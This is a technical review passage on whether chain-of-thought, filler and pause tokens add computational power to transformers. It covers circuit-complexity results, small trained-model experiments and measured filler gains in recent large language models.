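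Merrill and Sabharwal use this simulation to show that a chain of length proportional to $n$ is enough for every regular language, meaning every problem a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once. The word problem of A5 is one of these, because the machine only has to remember which of 60 products it has reached. The paper also shows that chains of polynomial length solve exactly the problems in P.

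By contrast, Li and colleagues argue that a chain of only $O(\log n)$ tokens doesn't take the model beyond TC0. With a two-symbol vocabulary and $n=1{,}000$, a chain of $\log_2 n$ tokens has about 10 symbols, so there are only 1,024 possible chains. A constant-depth circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one that the model would have written. For any fixed vocabulary, the circuit's size stays polynomial in $n$.

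But a polynomial number can be enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible chains of ten tokens. Under the theorem, that number is still polynomial in $n$, although no computer could check so many chains. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that ten tokens of reasoning are useless in a real model.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that for any reasonable length $r(n) \ge n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, transformers can solve strictly more problems with chains of length $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ than with chains of length $r(n)$. For example, a transformer with a chain of $n^{1.01}$ tokens can solve a problem that no transformer can solve with a chain of $n$ tokens, and therefore that none can solve in a single pass over the input.

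This result needs no unproved assumption, because it relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which says that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. But it concerns only the total amount of computation, which filler tokens also increase. It doesn't show that the extra steps have to happen one after another.

### What filler adds

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that the same kind of transformer, with a fixed number of layers and any polynomial number of blank filler tokens appended to its input, can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

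Filler can't take the model out of TC0, because it adds only width, and a polynomial number of extra positions keeps the circuit's size polynomial. The harder half of the proof shows that filler is enough to solve every problem in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal rely on the correspondence between TC0 problems and logical formulas about positions in the input. One example is the statement "there are positions $i$, $j$ and $k$ whose numbers sum to zero", which is close to the task that Pfau and colleagues' models solved with dots. For a list of 14 numbers there are $14^3 = 2{,}744$ ways to choose the three positions, and each choice gets its own filler token. At each filler token, the model retrieves the three numbers and checks their sum. In a later layer, it uses attention to average over the filler tokens and determine whether any check succeeded. A formula with $k$ variables needs about $n^k$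 filler tokens, and each layer evaluates one more level of the formula.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved a similar result for models with narrower vectors. With a fixed number of bits of precision, such a model can't compute every function in AC0 without pause tokens, but it can with polynomially many. With $O(\log n)$ bits, pause tokens raise its expressivity to TC0. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that these limits hold across many versions of the architecture and depend mainly on numerical precision and depth.

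Filler therefore lets a fixed-depth model compute more, but only within the constant-depth classes. If TC0 and NC1 are different, no polynomial number of filler tokens lets such a model multiply A5 permutations at every length, whereas about $n$ generated tokens do. If the uniform versions of the two classes are the same, the theorem implies that some transformer could solve the problem with filler alone.

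### The ceiling of a task

The results above are about solving a problem perfectly. If a problem lies outside TC0, every fixed-depth transformer gets some inputs wrong, but it might still get 99.9% of them right. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, therefore ask how accurate a constant-depth computation can be on average. They define the ceiling of a task as

$$\mathrm{shallow}_n(d,s) = \sup_{C}\ \Pr_{x,\,r}\left[\,C(x,r) = y(x)\,\right]$$

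where $C$ ranges over circuits with TC0 gates, depth at most $d$ and size at most $n^s$. Here $x$ is a random input of length $n$, $r$ is a string of random bits that the circuit may use, and $y(x)$ is the right answer. The definition fixes $d$ and $s$ in advance because otherwise, at any one length, a big enough circuit could be a lookup table with all the answers.

For long lists of random A5 permutations, the ceiling on a shallow circuit's accuracy is essentially 1/60, which is chance level (assuming a conjecture discussed below). For lists drawn from all 120 permutations of five objects, the ceiling is also about 1/60, which is twice chance level. A circuit can count the permutations made of an odd number of swaps, use the count to rule out half of the possible products, and guess among the other 60. The ceiling also depends on which inputs are likely. If almost every list of A5 permutations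 has at most three that move anything, a shallow circuit can pick those out and multiply them, so the ceiling is close to 1. The problem is still outside TC0 (under the same conjecture), because a circuit that solves it must also be correct on the rare lists with more than three.

He and colleagues prove three theorems, called Necessity, Depth and Locality. All three use the lemma that a procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is itself a shallow circuit, so its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. The values of $d$ and $s$ depend on the transformer and the procedure.

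To test whether a chain of thought is necessary, we can replace it before the model answers with something that doesn't depend on it, such as dots or a copy of the question. The passes that wrote the original chain then have no influence on the answer, which depends only on the shallow procedure that produces the replacement and the final pass that reads it. By the lemma, accuracy is at most the ceiling however the model was trained, and on long A5 problems the ceiling is 1/60.

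Depth rules out a shallow shortcut for writing the chain. Imagine a constant-depth imitator that tries to produce the same distribution of chains as the model. Let $\eta$ be the average distance between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Then

$$\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{ceiling} \le \eta$$

For example, if a model solves 90% of long A5 problems, every shallow imitator must have an $\eta$ of at least $0.90 - 0.017 = 0.883$. To prove this, He and colleagues use the imitator's text as the replacement chain. The swap can lower the model's accuracy by at most $\eta$, and by Necessity the resulting accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. So in a chain that raises accuracy above the ceiling, the tokens must build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input.

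Locality means that once the chain is complete, a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the question and the chain at least as accurately as the model does. This follows almost directly from the bound on one forward pass, because the pass that produces the answer is itself a shallow circuit. Locality doesn't imply that the answer appears in the chain in words, or that a person could follow the reasoning.

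He and colleagues conclude that all the serial reasoning happens in the chain. That is right for the part of the work that grows with the input, but the passes that write the chain do this work, much of it in hidden states that never appear as text. The final pass also has its own fixed number of layers, which may be enough for a substantial calculation on a short problem.

### Which conclusions rest on a conjecture

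The claim that a single pass can't multiply A5 permutations depends on TC0 and NC1 being different. Several of the other results don't.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| One forward pass with $O(\log n)$ bits stays within TC0 | Proved, under the assumptions about precision |
| About $n$ generated tokens solve the A5 problem | Proved |
| Polynomially many filler tokens give exactly TC0 | Proved for idealized attention |
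| A fixed-depth model without generated tokens can't solve the A5 problem | True if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| The ceiling for random A5 problems is 1/60 | True under a slightly stronger form of TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Polynomial chains solve more problems than polynomial filler, with $O(\log n)$ bits | True if TC0 ≠ P, which follows from TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| With a fixed number of bits, the ceiling for parity is 1/2 | Proved |

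The A5 ceiling needs a stronger assumption than the usual conjecture, which implies only that any family of TC0 circuits for the A5 problem makes a mistake at infinitely many input lengths. He and colleagues assume that any such family makes a mistake at every length beyond some point. Under the usual conjecture, their argument still gives the 1/60 bound at infinitely many lengths, but perhaps not at all large ones.

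It may seem surprising that one mistake at each length could imply an accuracy of only 1/60. The link is a way to disguise any list of permutations as a random one. For a list of three permutations $a$, $b$ and $c$, choose four random permutations $p$, $q$, $t$ and $u$ from A5, and replace the list with $p^{-1}aq$, $q^{-1}bt$ and $t^{-1}cu$. When we multiply the new list, $q$ and $t$ cancel with their inverses:

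$$(p^{-1}aq)(q^{-1}bt)(t^{-1}cu) = p^{-1}(abc)\,u$$

We know $p$ and $u$, so we can recover the original product from the disguised one, and the same method works for a list of any length. Suppose a shallow circuit beat 1/60 on random lists by more than a negligible margin. We could run it on many disguised copies of any list in parallel and work out the true product from the pattern of its answers. That would give a shallow circuit that solves every list, which contradicts the assumption.

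The result for parity doesn't depend on the conjecture, because AC0 provably can't compute parity. Generated tokens are therefore provably more powerful than filler tokens when the model has a fixed number of bits of precision. But parity mainly tests whether a model can count, and a single pass can do that with $O(\log n)$ bits, so parity is weaker evidence about serial depth than A5.

An unconditional limit also holds for $O(\log n)$ bits. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a proof that sufficiently uniform TC0 circuits can't compute the permanent of a matrix (the determinant with all its minus signs changed to plus), and their 2025 paper puts padded transformers in that class. However, the permanent is probably too hard for polynomial-length chains of thought as well, so this doesn't separate padding tokens from chain-of-thought tokens.

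### Short inputs and extra layers

All these limits apply to long enough inputs, but the theorems don't specify the length at which they begin to matter for a particular model. For example, there are 12,960,000 possible lists of four A5 permutations, so a large network could in principle memorize every product. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that transformers may solve such problems easily when $n$ is small.

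A model that multiplies permutations in pairs needs only one more round each time the list doubles in length, so adding layers lets it handle much longer lists in one pass. If a round took four layers, a 28-layer model could do seven rounds, enough for 128 permutations. One eight-layer model that He and colleagues trained without a chain got 88.6% of 64-permutation problems right. The 1/60 ceiling is therefore a poor guide to what a model with dozens of layers can do on a problem of ordinary length.

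The same doubling trick works for chains of lookups. Suppose a text lists each employee's manager in random order, and the question asks for the manager 1,000 levels above Ann. Following the links one by one takes 1,000 steps. But every position can first find its employee's manager, then use that manager's result to find the manager two levels up, then four, then eight. Ten doublings cover 1,024 levels. *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) shows that for a lookup task of this type with $k$ hops, a depth proportional to $\log k$ is enough, and is also necessary if a standard conjecture about parallel computing holds.

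Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* considers transformers whose depth grows with $\log n$, which a model can achieve by running the same layers more times on longer inputs. These transformers can determine whether a path connects two points in a network, which a fixed-depth transformer can't do if the usual conjectures hold. Their 2025 paper shows that transformers with this much depth and filler tokens can solve every problem in NC1, including the A5 problem at every length. For such a problem, a few extra rounds through the layers can replace a chain of $n$ tokens.

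Extra layers probably can't replace every chain. If the depth may grow as any fixed power of $\log n$, filler and repeated layers together reach NC, the class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Chains of polynomial length reach P, which most theorists believe is larger than NC. For example, finding the output of an arbitrary circuit is believed to be in P but not in NC. A gate may depend on a long line of earlier gates, and no general method of doubling is known for this problem.

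### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

If their assumptions hold, the limits on a single pass apply to every setting of the weights, so no training method can overcome them. The positive results are weaker because they show only that suitable weights exist.

Some of the constructions also rely on unrealistically exact attention. To find matching positions on the tape, Merrill and Sabharwal turn each number $x$ into the vector

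$$\phi(x) = \frac{(x,\ 1,\ -x,\ -1)}{\sqrt{2x^2+2}}$$

The dot product of $\phi(a)$ and $\phi(b)$ is 1 if $a=b$ and less than 1 otherwise, but for 100 and 101 it is about 0.999999995. The idealized attention in the proof puts all its weight on the highest score, even if the lead is tiny. In 16-bit arithmetic, 0.999999995 would round to 1, so the two positions would get the same score. A trained model might match positions in some other way, so the example doesn't prove a limit on real models, but it does mean we shouldn't read the proof as a description of how they work.

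Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their constructions don't imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. In the gate-by-gate proof, for example, the position signal supplies a complete wiring plan for the circuit. An ordinary model isn't given such a plan, so it has to learn from examples which intermediate results to write down and how to use them. Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to test separately whether a chain of thought helps in practice.

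## Small transformers trained with chains, filler or pauses

Li and colleagues chose four synthetic tasks in which every intermediate result is known. They trained transformers from scratch, separately for each task and input length, and varied the number of layers while keeping the hidden states at 512 numbers. Each model trained on a million batches of 64 newly generated examples. The tasks were:

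- modular addition: add up a list of numbers and give the remainder after division by 7 (or by 2, which makes the task the same as parity)
- permutation composition: multiply a list of permutations of five objects
- iterated squaring: square a number again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a prime $p$
- circuit evaluation: find the output of the last gate in a random circuit

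The theorems say that a single pass can handle the addition, so a chain of thought should matter most for the other three.

A chain can raise accuracy for reasons other than extra depth. A model trained on chains also gets a correct label for every intermediate result, while a model trained to answer directly gets a label only for the answer. Li and colleagues therefore added a condition they call "hint". In the permutation task, a hint model has to output the product of all the permutations so far as it reads along the list. These are the same products that a model with a chain outputs, but the hint model never receives the previous product as input, so it learns from the same labels without gaining depth.

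Hints did better than direct answers. On the three serial tasks, chains did better than both, and the gap was widest for models with few layers. For iterated squaring, one layer was enough with a chain. For permutations, accuracy without a chain mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. On modular addition, shallow models with hints did well up to a moderate length, and a chain helped mainly on longer inputs. Li and colleagues counted a chain model's answer as correct only if the model got every token of the chain right.

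So the labels alone don't explain the benefit. It is harder to tell whether the models without a chain had too few layers to represent a solution or whether training failed to find one that exists. For permutations, more layers help a lot. The eight-layer model that He and colleagues trained without a chain solved most problems with 64 permutations.

For iterated squaring, a shortcut exists. Cryptographers conjecture that nothing is much faster than squaring step by step, but only for certain moduli, such as the product of two large primes. Li and colleagues used primes below 1,000 and acknowledge that their version doesn't fully meet the conditions. When $p$ is prime and doesn't divide the starting number $r$, Fermat's little theorem gives

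$$r^{2^n} \equiv r^{\,2^n \bmod (p-1)} \pmod p$$

With $p=11$, squaring 2 five times gives 4, 5, 3, 9 and 4. The shortcut replaces the exponent $2^5=32$ with 2, its remainder when divided by 10, and computes $2^2=4$ directly. A model that learned the shortcut wouldn't need one step per squaring. Part of the chain's advantage on this task may therefore be that a single squaring is much easier to learn than the shortcut.

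### Dots and sums of three

Pfau and colleagues designed their main task, 3SUM, for the opposite purpose. The work splits into independent pieces, but they conjectured that there is too much of it for a small model to do in one pass without extra tokens.

In their version, each item on a list is a short string of digits, and the model has to determine whether any three items sum to zero in every digit, modulo 10. In the list 05, 75, 22 and 13, the first digits of the last three items (7, 2 and 1) sum to 10, and so do their second digits (5, 2 and 3). Since 10 is zero modulo 10, the answer is "True".

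A model can work with the 91 pairs in a list of 14 items instead of checking all 364 triplets separately. In one layer, a filler dot can attend to two items and add them. In the next layer, the same dot can attend to a third item that cancels the sum, if there is one. The answer position then attends to all the dots and checks whether any of them has a match. No pair depends on another pair's result, so the whole procedure fits into the four layers of the 34-million-parameter Llama-style transformer that Pfau and colleagues used.

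They trained it from scratch on 10 million examples and compared several kinds of training text. One was a chain that lists the sum of every pair, for example "AB 70 AC 27" for the items above. Another was a more natural chain that first looks for triplets whose first digits sum to zero, then checks their second digits. This chain is serial because what the model should write next depends on what it has already found. The table gives accuracies for items with three digits.

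| Training text | Tested with | List length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct answers | no extra tokens | 12 | 66% |
| half pair-sum chains, half dots | dots | 12 | 100% |
| half pair-sum chains, half dots | pair-sum chain | 12 | 100% |
| dots only | dots | 14 | about 71% |
| serial chains and dots | dots | 12 and 14 | no better than direct answers |

The direct-answer model scored 66%, which Pfau and colleagues describe as close to random, even though it made five times as many passes over its training data. When the input had only six items, models learned the task with or without dots.

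To check whether the model used the dots for computation, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained model except for its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. The retrained layer could have been solving the problem by itself, so they repeated the test on a model trained on an easier version, with ten one-digit items. That model answered every problem correctly with 2% of its dots, so the dots held useful results only when the problem was hard enough to need them.

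A second task, 2SUM-Transform, shows another way filler can help. The model must count the pairs that sum to zero, but the digits are scrambled, and the key for unscrambling them is in the last token. Because of the causal mask, the positions holding the items cannot attend to that token. The filler repeats the scrambled items after the key, which gives the model a second set of positions that can attend to both. The best of five runs reached 93.6% accuracy with this filler, compared with 95.1% for a chain and 78.7% for direct answers, though results varied a lot between runs. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%.

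Many ordinary prompts, such as a long document followed by a question about it, have the same structure. In these prompts, extra positions after the question do work that positions before it couldn't, however much spare capacity the model has at those earlier positions.

### Why the training text mattered so much

The same model scored either 100% or close to chance, depending on its training data. A model trained only on dots gets feedback only from the final "True" or "False", because the dots contain no information about the intermediate steps. Pair-sum chains add feedback on those steps, which trains the model to compute each pair's sum at its own position. The model uses the same weights for chains and dots, so it can do the same computation when the visible tokens are dots.

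Training on serial chains doesn't transfer to dots in this way, because it teaches the model to use the content of earlier tokens, and dots have no content. Pfau and colleagues trained nine models on serial chains, and eight failed to benefit from dots. The ninth, whose lists had only ten items, scored above 95%, but it still reached 93% after they removed nine tenths of its dots, so it probably didn't rely on them much. This matters for language models because people tend to write out their reasoning serially, following whatever looks promising. A model trained only on such text would have to learn the parallel method without examples.

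Pfau and colleagues expect filler to help when a problem's definition nests three or more "there exists" or "for all" clauses, as 3SUM's does. A single attention layer can already handle two, because it compares every position with every other. For deeper nesting, their construction uses one filler token for each combination of items. It relies on position signals that allow modular arithmetic on positions, and they say it isn't clear that standard position signals allow this.

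It is also unproven that a transformer needs filler for 3SUM at these lengths. Pfau and colleagues cite a rough theoretical limit under which a network with 10 million parameters could solve lists of up to 10,000 items without any. They call this limit unrealistically loose, since their larger network failed at 12 items. But a solution might exist that training didn't find. The most cautious reading is that filler dots made a parallel solution learnable for a four-layer model, whether or not it could have represented one without them.

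### Parity, with and without pauses

London and Kanade found the same learning problem with a much easier function. They trained two-layer transformers with hidden states of only 32 numbers to compute the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits, using 500,000 training examples for each length. When the only label was the final answer, no model beat chance at any length, with or without pause tokens. Yet parity has a simple two-step solution. The first step checks in parallel whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, at least three, and so on. The second step alternately adds and subtracts the results. For example, the string 10110 has three 1s, so the checks give 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and $1-1+1-0+0=1$, which means the number of 1s is odd.

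London and Kanade then gave the models these checks as extra labels, one for each pause token. A model with as many pauses as bits stayed well above the ordinary model, whose accuracy fell to chance by a length of 100. A model with neither pauses nor a causal mask stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and the model with pauses did even better. So seeing the whole input from many positions accounts for a large part of the benefit, as in 2SUM-Transform. London and Kanade think the rest may come from having separate positions for intermediate results.

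The comparison with the ordinary model isn't quite fair because its labels were different. In that model, only the last bit's position can attend to the whole string, so London and Kanade labelled each position with the parity of the bits so far. Each label is the answer to a separate parity problem. The unmasked model is the better comparison because it had the same labels as the model with pauses. Attention patterns in the model with pauses only partly fit the two-step method. The first layer attended almost evenly to the whole input, as the method requires, but the second layer concentrated on some of the pause tokens and neglected others.

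Pauses aren't strictly necessary for parity either. Li and colleagues report that a single layer was enough without pauses in their experiments, with hidden states 16 times as wide and 64 million training examples. Whether a small model needs extra tokens can therefore depend on its width, data and labels as much as on its depth.

### Pauses in ordinary text

The first experiments to train language models extensively with pauses predate this work on dots. In *Think Before You Speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) inserted a pause token at random places in ordinary web text and trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters to predict the text around it. They excluded from the loss every position where the next token was a pause, so the models never learned to produce pauses. When fine-tuning on a task, they added pauses between the question and the answer and ignored the model's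 output until the last pause.

With pauses in both stages, the larger model improved on eight of nine tasks. The biggest gain Goyal and colleagues highlight was 18 points in exact-match score on SQuAD, a test in which the model finds the answer to a question in a given passage. The model gained 8 points on CommonSenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, but only 1 point on GSM8K. This is roughly what we would expect if pauses add width but no depth, because a model can search a passage in parallel, while math word problems often have steps that build on each other. Cheng and Van Durme's pause tokens also helped very little on GSM8K. However, the nine tasks also differ in format and scoring rules, so we can't tell from these results what caused the pattern.

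Adding pauses only during fine-tuning didn't give consistent gains. This may be because a standard model is pretrained to predict the next token immediately, and a small fine-tuning set isn't enough to train it to spread computation over the pauses.

Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Breath*, identify another obstacle. Because of the causal mask, a model at one pause can't tell whether another pause will follow. It has to be ready to answer at every step, which may keep it from using several pauses together. The training method also counts only the last prediction, even if the model already had a good one before the pauses.

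Their solution is to give the model a "don't know" output. Let $t_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token at step $i$, and let $d_i$ be the probability it gives to "don't know". With up to $M$ steps per token and no penalty for waiting, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i\, t_i, \qquad s_i = (1-d_i)\prod_{j<i} d_j$$

where $s_i$ is the probability of answering at step $i$, and $d_M=0$ because the model has to answer at the last step. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 immediately but 0.3 after one pause. The older method would count only the 0.3. Under the new loss, training pushes $d_1$ toward zero so that the model keeps the 0.5. If the numbers were the other way round, training would push $d_1$ up and the model would wait.

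This doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps. In the experiments, the same number of pauses follows every token whether or not the model outputs "don't know", and that output only determines which of the predictions counts. The pauses are filler because the model can process them in parallel with the token they follow.

Galashov and colleagues fine-tuned two of Google's Gemma models on web text, with up to three pauses after every token. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if ten tokens were equally likely.

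| Training | Gemma 1 2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| no pauses | 12.173 | 10.670 |
| no pauses, four times as much text | 11.953 | 10.694 |
| three pauses, older method | 11.983 | 10.359 |
| one pause, new loss | 11.865 | 10.351 |
| three pauses, new loss | 11.657 | 10.131 |

With the new loss, one pause did slightly better than three pauses with the older method. The second row is an important control because a model with three pauses per token processes four times as many positions, and could use that computation to process more text instead. For the smaller model, more text was about as good as three pauses with the older method, and only the new loss was clearly better than more text. When Galashov and colleagues trained the smaller architecture from scratch, the new loss again did best, with a perplexity of 12.054, against 12.500 for the older method and 12.893 without pauses.

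On GSM8K, the larger model solved 47.6% of problems without pauses, 53.2% with the older method and 53.9% with the new loss. Most of the gain came from adding pauses, and the new loss added less than a point, although that difference was statistically significant over ten runs. These models also wrote a chain of thought, with three pauses after each of its tokens, so the generated tokens supplied depth while the pauses added width at every step. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the scores were 49.2%, 52.7% and 54.0%. The HellaSwag scores are hard to interpret because they range from 24.7% to 27.9%, where guessing gives 25%, and Qasim and colleagues measured 49.2% for a Gemma model of the same generation and size. Something in the fine-tuning or scoring seems to have lowered every version's score.

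The trained model rarely used pauses after "didn" or "according", where the next token is nearly certain, and used many after plural nouns such as "students" and "games", which many different words can follow. The probability of "don't know" also correlated weakly to moderately with how much the next step improved the prediction (between 0.16 and 0.38, depending on the step).

Unlike Goyal and colleagues, Galashov and colleagues got gains from fine-tuning alone, even with the older method. They suggest that three changes may explain this: they gave each consecutive pause its own embedding, gave all the pauses in a row the same position number, and put pauses after every token instead of at a few random places. The amount of training may matter too. Their fine-tuning set had 6.4 million sequences of 2,048 tokens, about 13 billion tokens of general web text, which is closer to a second round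 of pretraining than to fine-tuning on one task.

### From synthetic tasks to language models

With synthetic tasks, researchers know exactly which computation a problem requires. But each model learns only one task from random inputs, often at one fixed length, and gets its intermediate labels from a program that implements the right method. Internet text has no such program to supply labels. Pfau and colleagues therefore left open how often natural language contains problems that split into parallel pieces, and whether ordinary text gives a model enough training in solving them in parallel.

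Language models also have more layers than these small transformers. Four layers were too few to solve 3SUM reliably on 12-item lists without dots, but a model with dozens of layers might solve the same lists in one pass and have no use for dots. Pfau and colleagues worried that large models would need a prohibitive number of filler tokens before any benefit appeared. They found that making the items longer helped, with a benefit appearing on lists of only eight items when each item had six digits. But they expected integer addition to be too simple to show a benefit in large models.

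That expectation has not held up. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler helps large open models, including DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, add numbers they first have to recall, with only five examples of the format in the prompt. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also finds gains in a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, and the size of the gains depends on which words serve as filler. So the failure of small models to learn from dots alone poorly predicted what pretraining on a huge and varied body of text can produce. The small experiments don't explain how large models acquired the ability, because nobody labeled intermediate results for the large models' filler positions.

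Researchers also continue to train models to use special tokens. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a model to use abstract tokens, which have no meaning in ordinary language, as its reasoning trace. If the model generates these tokens itself, they can add sequential depth just as words do.

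## Large language models given filler in place of reasoning

The first large language models that researchers tested with filler hadn't been trained to use it, and it didn't help them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave eight multiple-choice tests to a chat model with 175 billion parameters. The model first wrote out its reasoning, usually in three to six sentences. The researchers then replaced that reasoning with a row of "..." tokens and asked for the answer. They varied the length of the row, up to the length of the longest of 100 chains of thought the model had written for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any test, and it fell slightly on some, such as TruthfulQA.

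Lanham and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone doesn't explain why a chain of thought helps. That is a fair conclusion for this model, but on most of the tests written reasoning improved accuracy only slightly, so there was little improvement for filler to match. Reasoning raised accuracy by more than 5 points on only one test, a set of algebra problems called AQuA, where the score went from 28% to 43%. On the easiest science questions, the model scored 96% with or without reasoning.

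Other tests in 2023 had similar results. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better when they wrote irrelevant text, such as the alphabet, before answering. GPT-4 gained about 10 points on the word problems in GSM8K but did not improve at continuing quadratic sequences. Since this was the only clear gain, it could easily have been a quirk.

### Gains in newer models

*Reading Between the Dots* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that filler improved the performance of several newer models from Anthropic and Google, though they had not been trained to use it. Some of his questions required linking three facts, such as who sang a given song, who the singer's mother is, and what year she was born. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on these three-hop questions rose from 18% to 34% with 300 counting tokens before the answer.

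The gains on math problems are smaller. On one set, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 51.1% with a count to 300 as filler. Repeating the problem several times helped about as much as counting. Pfau and colleagues similarly repeated the scrambled items in one of their tasks.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer et al.) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The prompts contained five solved examples with filler, followed by the question, more filler, and the word "Answer:". The table shows accuracy with and without filler.

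| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| add two facts | the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| two hops | the last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| equations | ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

When DeepSeek V3 had to recall only one fact and add a given number to it, filler raised its score from 54% to about 72%. Anywhere from 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters produced this gain. Scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse, and very long filler of any kind started to lower accuracy again. When the model had to add two facts, the overall gain was small, but many individual answers changed. On a set of 1,500 questions, one kind of filler corrected 135 wrong answers, so it must also have made many right answers wrong.

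A Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters gained less, improving by 4 points on the letter questions and not at all on addition.

### Seventeen kinds of filler

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Vatsal Baherwani, Tom Goldstein and Ashwinee Panda compared 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, digits of pi, animal names, US states and the word "pause" repeated. They used three tasks: multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating an expression with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a short piece of code.

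Stopping a model from reasoning in writing takes some care. Baherwani and colleagues told the models to give only the number, and switched off the separate reasoning mode where there was one. They then inserted the filler and the word "Answer:" into the model's own reply, so that the next token had to begin the answer. When they instead asked Opus 4.5 to count for itself, it wrote out reasoning in about 60% of its replies. They discarded those replies, and the rest were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.0% when they inserted the text. Presumably the model had reasoned in writing on the harder problems, so discarding those replies left only the easier ones.

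The paper's apparent 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic is unreliable because the model's interface doesn't allow inserted text, and the model wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its replies. The table below leaves out the three models with this problem and shows some of the rest, all with filler that counts from 1 to 100.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
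| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The paper describes its margins of error as 95% confidence intervals, but they look too narrow. For Opus 4.5's arithmetic score of 45.8% on 1,000 problems, it gives a margin of 1.6 points, which is one standard error, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide. Even with wider intervals, the gains for Opus 4.5 are far too large to be noise, but changes of 2 or 3 points in the table may be noise.

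Filler helped DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick only on multiplication, but Opus 4.5 gained about as much on nested arithmetic. Baherwani and colleagues explain the failures by arguing that filler can't help a model that can hardly do the task to begin with. A difference in how much of the work can be done in parallel could also explain the results for DeepSeek and Llama, though not Opus 4.5's gain on nested arithmetic. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 products of single digits, none of which depends on another, while the outer operations in a nested expression have to wait for the inner ones.

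In Qwen3-235B, the model they studied most closely, the effect of filler depended on the task and the prompt. All 17 kinds of filler helped it count variables, but none helped with nested arithmetic. On multiplication, the effect depended on the number of solved examples in the prompt. Random numbers and digits of pi made the model worse without examples, but better with ten examples that contained the same filler. In general, the kinds of filler that did the most harm without examples did the most good with them. Lanham and colleagues gave their model no such examples, so differences in prompts, rather than models, may explain part of the change in results after 2023.

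The gains on this task were small. In the best setting, the average gain over all 17 kinds of filler was 3.0 points. With 100 filler tokens and 20 examples, it was 0.1 points, and eight of the 17 kinds lowered accuracy.

Filler can also help a model do a second task alongside the first. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to answer "N/A" if the product was odd. It followed this rule for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on even products didn't suffer. Extra width should make it easier to do two separate tasks at once. This rule is easy, though, because a product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so the model can apply it without knowing the product. With harder rules, such as answering "N/A" if the product leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, the model rarely complied and filler made no significant difference.

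### Filler as a cue

Filler could raise accuracy even if the model doesn't use the extra tokens to work on the problem. A model's answers are sensitive to many details in the prompt, and telling it that it has "extra space to process the problem" might make a careful answer more likely.

Some further runs with Opus 4.5 on the math problems mentioned above tested this directly.

| Prompt | Accuracy |
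|---|---|
| no filler | 45.2% |
| filler, described as space to process the problem | 51.1% |
| filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| no filler, although the prompt promises it | 45.8% |

The wording made almost no difference, and the promise alone had no clear effect. Baherwani and colleagues got the same result on their own problems, where removing the explanation changed Opus 4.5's multiplication score from 80.7% to 80.8%. So the gain comes from the tokens, not the instructions. But these runs don't show whether the model uses the tokens as working space or whether their mere presence changes how it answers.

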